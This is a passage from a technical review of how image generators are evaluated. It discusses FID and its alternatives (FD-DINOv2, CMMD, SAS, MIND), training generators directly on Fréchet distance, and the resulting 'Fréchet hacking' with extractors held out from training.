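RAE trains its generator to produce DINOv2 features, so a perfect generator would match the distribution of those features in the real photographs. FD-DINOv2 measures almost the same thing. RAE uses a smaller version of DINOv2 than the score does, but this does little to prevent the score from favoring RAE, since Stein and colleagues found that the two sizes gave highly correlated distances.

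FD-DINOv2 doesn't necessarily overrate these generators. If DINOv2's features track appearance closely, a generator that learns to match them should produce better pictures. The score is misleading only if DINOv2 has a large perceptual null space of its own, so that a generator can match its features in ways people don't see. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection experiment can't show whether DINOv2 has one, because they always chose the pictures with Inception-v3.

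A November 2026 paper has a possible example. Seri, Malnick and Avidan (2026), in *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models*, present RSD, a method that shifts a text-to-image generator's starting noise slightly towards the average features of real pictures with similar captions. They tried it on three generators and three collections. One of the generators, SeFi-Image, works partly in DINOv2 features, and the researchers note that CMMD is then the more independent check. On COCO photographs the scores for SeFi-Image disagree:

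| Score (lower is better) | SeFi-Image as released | With RSD |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 37.32 | 31.60 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 475.1 | 470.6 |
| CMMD | 0.559 | 0.602 |

FID improves by 15% and FD-DINOv2 by 1%, while CMMD gets 8% worse. A leak would produce this pattern, but the evidence for one is weak. This is the only one of the nine settings in which RSD did not have the best CMMD, and on anime and paintings RSD improved SeFi-Image on both CMMD and FD-DINOv2. The change in FD-DINOv2 is also small, and the scores were measured on 5,000 pictures.

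CMMD can lose its independence in the same way. Scale-RAE, another generator in the study, works in the features of SigLIP-2, a network trained on images and text much as CLIP was, so FD-DINOv2 is probably the more independent check for it. The choice of a fair extractor therefore depends on how the generator was trained.

### The reference photographs

Some disagreements between scores and people persist whichever extractor researchers use. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps per picture and compared the results with six collections of photographs and artwork. ImageReward, the score trained to predict human preferences, generally rose with more steps. FID also improved when measured against two collections of faces, but it got worse against ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, another collection of everyday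 photographs.

Lee and Pak explain the difference by how tightly the reference pictures cluster in feature space. They take the distance $d_{80}(x_i)$ from each real picture to its 80th nearest neighbour and average over the $n$ pictures:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log d_{80}(x_i)$$

The typical distance works out at about 12 for the FFHQ faces and 16 for Flickr30K. This density accounted for 71% of the variation between collections in how FID responded to extra steps. When the researchers replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, the response still differed between collections, and density accounted for 83% of the variation. (The percentages give the share of the variation that density explains, so they don't show that the reference collection matters more with DINOv2.)

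Precision measures whether generated pictures resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the real variety the generator covers. FID followed precision on faces, but it followed recall more closely on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. If extra steps make pictures cleaner but less varied, this could explain why FID can improve on faces and get worse on everyday scenes.

The study covered six collections, two of them faces, so almost any trait that distinguishes faces from other subjects would explain the data as well as density does. It also used ImageReward instead of human judges. Still, its result agrees with the earlier finding that FD-DINOv2 ranked four versions of Stable Diffusion in the same order as FID, contrary to users' preferences. Such conflicts come from comparing a generator with a particular collection, so a new extractor can't remove them.

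### A separate classifier for each generator

Ristori and colleagues avoid pretrained extractors altogether. For each generator, they train a small classifier to tell 45,000 of its pictures from 45,000 real ones. They then use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a decision, to make a saliency map of the evidence the classifier used. Their score combines the two:

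$$\mathrm{SAS} = a + a^{100}\,(1 - s)$$

Here $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and $s$ summarises the strength of the saliency maps. A lower SAS should mean more realistic pictures. Because $a$ is raised to the 100th power, the maps matter only when the classifier is almost perfect. The value of $a^{100}$ is 0.37 at 99% accuracy and 0.006 at 95%.

SAS correlated with human error at −0.77 on CIFAR-10, −0.69 on ImageNet, −0.96 on bedrooms and −0.90 on faces. All four correlations were statistically significant, which was not true of FID or FD-DINOv2. SAS did much better than FD-DINOv2 on faces, but somewhat worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It takes only about 35 minutes per generator, compared with 25 for FD-DINOv2.

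ImageNet's labels can't bias these classifiers, which learn only from the pictures under test. But a classifier can detect traces that no person would notice. Classifiers trained on faces detected 99.5% of their own generator's pictures but only 0.03% of other generators', so they had learned to recognise each generator's signature, not realism in general. The formula also needs adjusting by hand. The researchers summarise each map by its median, which worked best of the eight options they compared on these same generators. With an average instead, the correlation on ImageNet drops to −0.58 and is no longer significant. SAS still needs to be tested on generators that weren't used to design it.

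### FD-DINOv2 beside FID

Stein and colleagues called for researchers to replace Inception-v3 completely, but researchers have mostly used FD-DINOv2 as a second score alongside FID. The AlphaFlow paper reports both, and Lee and Pak use FD-DINOv2 to check a result about FID. Seri and colleagues report FID in their main tables and FD-DINOv2 in their supplement. Zheng and colleagues give only FIDs when they summarise RAE's results in their abstract.

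Reporting FD-DINOv2 alongside FID is useful because the best ImageNet generators now have lower FIDs than real validation photographs, which makes further progress hard to interpret. In Stein and colleagues' 2023 results, the validation photographs still had a much better FD-DINOv2 (21) than the best of the eleven generators (79).

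## What happens when a generator is trained to lower the score

Most researchers train a generator on some other objective and compute its FID afterwards. Since April 2026 they have also had a practical way to train it on the Fréchet distance itself. This is a hard test for a feature extractor, because training changes the pictures in whatever way lowers the distance. Training will not remove a visible flaw that hardly affects the features, and it may make a flaw more common if that lowers the distance.

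Yang and colleagues, who developed the method, conclude that every feature extractor discards some information and so has blind spots. Their experiments and several follow-ups support this, though some of the failures come from the Fréchet formula rather than the features.

### How FD-loss works

A generator can in principle be trained to lower the FID directly, because it is possible to calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score. The obstacle was sample size, since a reliable FID takes about 50,000 images, too many to process at every training step, and a typical batch of 1,024 is too small to estimate the covariance. When Yang and colleagues trained a small one-step generator called pMF-B using the FID computed from single batches, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

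Their method, FD-loss, computes the distance over many pictures but adjusts the generator using only the newest ones. It starts from a generator that already works, and repeats these steps:

1. The generator makes 1,024 pictures, and the extractor turns them into features.
2. The program combines these features with what it has stored from earlier batches. One version stores the features of the last 50,000 or so pictures in a queue. The other stores only running averages of the features and of their products:

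$$\mu_g = \beta\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_g = \beta\,M_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g\mu_g^\top$$

3. It computes the Fréchet distance between these statistics and those of the real photographs.
4. It works out how the distance depends on the 1,024 new pictures, treating everything stored as fixed, and adjusts the generator to lower it.

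$M$ is the average, across pictures, of the product of each pair of features. β is usually 0.999, so a batch from 1,000 steps ago still has about 37% of the newest batch's weight. The real photographs enter only through their mean and covariance, which the researchers compute once in advance.

Both versions worked. The queue brought pMF-B's FID down to 0.89 and the running average brought it down to 0.81.

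### Scores better than real photographs

The largest generator in each of three families reached an FID of 0.72 after longer training on Inception-v3 features, compared with 1.68 for real validation photographs. In one of these families, FD-loss lowered JiT-L's one-step FID from 291.59 to 0.73.

An FID of 0.72 is probably close to the lowest possible value. Kubaty and colleagues' measurements on LlamaGen imply that sampling error adds about 0.57 to the FID of 50,000 pictures with labels spread evenly across the classes. If the same holds for these generators, only about 0.15 of the 0.72 comes from a real difference between their pictures and the training photographs.

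Sampling error of that size would explain only about a third of the validation photographs' 1.68. The rest is probably because Inception-v3 was trained on the training photographs, and classifiers tend to be more certain about pictures they were trained on. The Inception Scores fit this explanation. The nine generators that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception-v3 features alone started with scores between 254 and 296 and finished between 294 and 299, while validation photographs score 232. Matching the training photographs' statistics may therefore also reproduce the classifier's extra certainty about them. If so, validation photographs score worse than generated images partly because the classifier was not trained on them, which is unrelated to how they look. Computing the Inception Score of the training photographs with the same software would test this.

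### Training on one extractor and testing on the others

To check whether such gains carry over to other features, Yang and colleagues used FDr6, their average over six extractors $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi} = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr6} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}$$

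A ratio of 2 means the generated pictures are twice as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The six extractors are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP-2 and CLIP.

The researchers trained pMF-B on one extractor at a time and measured each result with all six. The columns between FID and FDr6 give the ratios.

| Trained on | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP-2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
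|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FD-loss | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP-2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
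| SigLIP-2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on SigLIP-2 more than doubled the FID but cut FDr6 by more than half. Yang and colleagues also looked at the pictures and found that the generator with the lowest FID did not make the best images, and that training on the newer networks gave objects better structure.

FDr6 exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Before training, SigLIP-2 and CLIP accounted for two thirds of pMF-B's FDr6, and Inception-v3 for only 2%. More than half of the improvement from SigLIP-2 training came from the SigLIP-2 ratio. The CLIP column is a fairer test because none of these runs trained on CLIP. SigLIP-2 training did much better there than Inception-v3 training (10.84 against 21.07). But CLIP and SigLIP-2 both learned from captions and may share blind spots, just as two ImageNet classifiers can. MAE learned without captions,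 and Inception-v3 training did slightly better on its ratio.

The higher FIDs in the lower half of the table may also partly reflect a real loss of variety. SigLIP-2 training raised the Inception Score to 399, a value typical of strong guidance, which makes images of the same class too similar. Yang and colleagues report recall, which would reveal such a loss, only for generators trained on Inception-v3 alone or on the combination in the last row.

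That combination lowered both FID and FDr6, so lowering one doesn't require raising the other. With it, the largest pMF generator, pMF-H, reached an FID of 0.77 and an FDr6 of 1.89.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. People preferred generators trained with the combined FD-loss to the original versions in all three families. They still preferred real validation photographs to every generator tested, including pMF-H, which came closest.

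This result counts against ConvNeXt and MAE as well as Inception-v3. The trained pMF-H had a ratio of 0.46 with Inception-v3, 0.57 with ConvNeXt and 0.35 with MAE, so by all three measures its pictures were closer to the training set than real photographs are. MAE learned without labels, and pMF-H's training never used ConvNeXt. The photographs scored better with DINOv2 (1.74), SigLIP-2 (2.46) and CLIP (5.77), which matches the voters' judgment.

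The vote doesn't show what people think of training on Inception-v3 alone, since every trained generator in the study used the combination. Defenders of FID can point to other evidence that such training improves pictures. Yang and colleagues say that pMF-B's pictures looked better after it. In the table, the distance also fell with every other extractor, by 38% with MAE, 26% with DINOv2 and only 10% with CLIP. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered the FID of StyleGAN2's faces by 66% by selecting images alone, FD-CLIP fell by 4%. The datasets differ, but the broader fall across extractors after training suggests that part of the gain was real.

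The improvement was still far smaller than you would expect from the 76% fall in FID. Yang and colleagues say the resulting generator, which had an FID of 0.81, did not necessarily produce better-looking images than generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5.

### Fréchet hacking

For the JiT generators, training on Inception-v3 alone made FDr6 worse at every size:

| Generator | FID before | FID after | FDr6 before | FDr6 after |
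|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

The comparison puts the trained generators at a disadvantage, because they took one step per picture and the original generators took 50. But JiT-B reached an FDr6 of 5.53 in one step after training on the three extractors together, so the number of steps can't be the main problem.

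Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* with LlamaGen, which builds a picture piece by piece from a fixed set of codes. A short run on Inception-v3 alone lowered its FID from 5.30 to 3.06 but slightly worsened its FDr6, from 16.76 to 16.97. With all three extractors, the FID fell only to 4.09, but FDr6 improved to 12.30. These were single runs, so the small rise in FDr6 could be chance, but FDr6 did not improve even though the FID fell by 42%.

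Gao and colleagues use the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where the distance used in training keeps falling while the pictures, or the distances in other features, stop improving or get worse. They tracked JiT-B as it was trained to lower the distance in Inception-v3 features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception-v3 ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Both ratios use the same Fréchet formula, so the disagreement must come from the features.

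Gao and colleagues also lowered the FID without training the generator. They kept pMF-B fixed and optimised a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They regard this as a blind spot of Inception-v3's features, but the experiment can't rule out the FID formula as the cause, because a fuller comparison of the same features might have detected the noise.

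In a more extreme case, Yang and colleagues deliberately trained pMF-B too hard on both FID and the Inception Score, using 100 times the usual learning rate. The Inception Score reached 660, almost three times that of real photographs, and the FID improved to 2.09. But the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66. Other early attempts repeatedly produced poor pictures with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores of 500 to 900.

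### A feature space that changes during training

If training against fixed features leaves some flaws uncorrected, one remedy is to keep changing the features. Gao and colleagues do this in AdvFD, which keeps the three fixed extractors of the combined FD-loss and adds a fourth that learns alongside the generator. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With all four extractors held fixed, the program adjusts the generator to lower the Fréchet distances.
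2. With the generator held fixed, it adjusts the fourth extractor to raise the distance between real and generated pictures.

The second step looks for features in which the generated pictures still differ from real ones, much as a GAN's discriminator does. The extractor produces features rather than the score a discriminator gives each picture, and the Fréchet formula then compares the means and covariances of those features.

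There is a trivial way to raise the distance, which is to make all the features larger. Doubling every feature quadruples the distance without revealing anything new. AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the features $\psi(x)$ with the mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$ of the real pictures:

$$\bar\psi(x) = \big(\psi(x)-\mu_p\big)\,(\Sigma_p+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

After this step, real features have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1 in every direction, whatever their original scale. The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable. Without the rescaling, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images degraded severely.

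The table compares AdvFD with three alternatives on JiT-B. FDr3 is the average ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training.

| Training of JiT-B | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on three extractors | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, for as long as AdvFD takes | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| With a fourth extractor that stays fixed | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

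Training longer and adding another extractor each made every score worse on its own, so neither explains the gain. The longer run isn't an example of Fréchet hacking, because its FID, which was part of the training target, also got worse. AdvFD lowered FDr3 for all six generators in the study, by 41% for JiT-L but only 7% for pMF-H, whose FDr3 was already low.

The fourth extractor worked best when it started as a copy of Inception-v3. Starting from SigLIP-2 or MAE helped less, and starting from an Inception network with random weights gave a slightly worse FDr6 than plain FD-loss. An ImageNet classifier is therefore a good starting point for detecting flaws, if it can keep learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that SigLIP-2 and MAE are less sensitive to fine texture because they divide a picture into patches and pool the results.

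The evidence for AdvFD is mostly Fréchet distances, along with sample pictures that look cleaner. With AdvFD, JiT-B still has an FDr3 of 6.03, six times that of real photographs.

### Keeping some extractors out of training

Once a generator has trained on a score, that score is no longer independent evidence of quality. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the FID of 0.72 out of their comparison in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*. They report an FID of 1.19 for their own one-step generator, which learned to match real pictures in the features of two other networks. Because ConvNeXt was one of those two, they drop it from FDr6 and average the remaining five.

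They also show how easily this safeguard can fail. When they trained a smaller version on SigLIP-2, MAE and Inception-v3 features instead, the five-extractor average fell from 11.23 to 6.13, but they warn that three of the five extractors had now been used in training. FID worsened from 1.38 to 1.65, even though Inception-v3 was one of the three.

Held-out extractors can also confirm that a gain is real. Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied the combined FD-loss to eight generators, and the distance fell in ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP features for all eight. For the generator VAR-d16, FD-DINOv2 fell from 150 to 64 and FD-CLIP from 104 to 46.

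### Noise that matches the mean and covariance

Some failures would remain even if the features were perfect, because FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose one feature has the values −2, 0, 0 and 2 on four real pictures, and −1.41, −1.41, 1.41 and 1.41 on four generated ones. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so the Fréchet distance is 0, although no generated value equals a real one. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that any set of features that vary at all has such a counterpart.

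Chen then tested this with actual images, adjusting the pixels of 512 random-noise images, each 64×64, until the mean and covariance of their Inception-v3 features approached those of a sample of ImageNet photographs. The images remained unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, while a second sample of real photographs scored 58.6. Both values are high because the sets were so small. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted noise scored 31.1 and real photographs scored 76.0.

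The experiment shows only that images can have a low FID without being recognisable. It doesn't show that noise would beat real photographs in an ordinary test, because the optimisation targeted the exact statistics of one small sample, including chance features that a second sample of photographs can't share. A generator is also unlikely to produce such images by accident.

To find out whether the features or the formula was at fault, Chen ran a different test, ZID, on the same features. ZID measures in six ways how similar the features are within each set, then repeats the calculation after shuffling which pictures count as real. The noise scored 17.2, higher than in any of the 499 shuffles, while the second set of photographs scored 0.86, well within the range expected by chance. The features therefore contained enough information to tell noise from photographs, but FID did not detect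 the difference. Neither did KID, which was close to zero for both sets.

The features are probably part of the problem, though. In a separate test with 450 pictures, ZID gave BigGAN-deep at least 328, far more than it gave the noise. Chen cautions that scores from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that Inception-v3's features place the optimised noise closer to real photographs than they place BigGAN-deep's recognisable pictures, which a better formula would not correct.

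Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, also attack FID by matching means and covariances, but they start from ordinary pictures and lower the score without visibly altering them. Their alternative, the Monge Inception Distance, compares whole distributions one direction at a time:

$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\,\mathrm{sort}(u_i^\top X)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i^\top Y)_j\,\big|^2$$

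MIND compares equal numbers of real and generated pictures, each described by 2,048 features, along random directions. For each direction, it reduces every picture to one number, sorts the real and generated lists, and compares them entry by entry. In the four-picture example, the average squared difference is 1.17, while the Fréchet distance is 0. Berthet and colleagues report that MIND resists their attack much better than FID does.

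A score with a better formula still depends on the class mix. Chen removed two of the ten classes from real CIFAR-10 pictures and tested how often each score detected the change with 200 pictures per set. FID detected it in 93% of trials, ZID in 85% and MIND in 83%.

### Whether class bias explains these failures

None of these papers reports the mix of classes that a classifier assigned to the generated pictures as training went on. The mix is unlikely to explain much of the fall in FID, because Yang and colleagues requested exactly 50 pictures of each class for every score, and Gao and colleagues drew the classes evenly during training.

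The earlier estimate for random labels supports this. In that estimate, errors of 14% in the class counts add 0.11 to the FID, and the effect grows with the square of the error. For such errors to explain all of pMF-B's fall in FID from 3.31 to 0.81, the typical class count would have had to be off by about two thirds before training. A generator that follows class requests even moderately well would not be that far off, although errors shared by similar classes would add more to the FID.

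Class information could still have affected the scores through each picture's less likely classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that matching the ten most likely classes of each picture lowers FID far more than matching only the top one. A generator trained on Inception-v3 features could lower FID in the same way while producing exactly the classes requested. The classifier's predictions did change, since all nine Inception Scores moved to between 294 and 299. Comparing each picture's likely classes before and after training would show how much of the fall in FID came from changes in those classes.

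FD-loss also doesn't measure whether each picture matches the requested class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that it pools features over all classes, so a generator that drew spaniels when asked for setters and vice versa would get the same distance as one that drew both correctly.

The table of single extractors provides the strongest hint that labels matter. Training on ConvNeXt halved pMF-B's FID, while training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP-2 raised it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to network design, because Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks and the other three are transformers. They list ConvNeXt as self-supervised, but the name of the version they used indicates that it was later trained on ImageNet labels. The convolutional networks are therefore also the only two of the five trained on those labels, so the results fit either explanation. Training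 on SwAV's ResNet-50, which is convolutional but learned without labels, would help distinguish between them.
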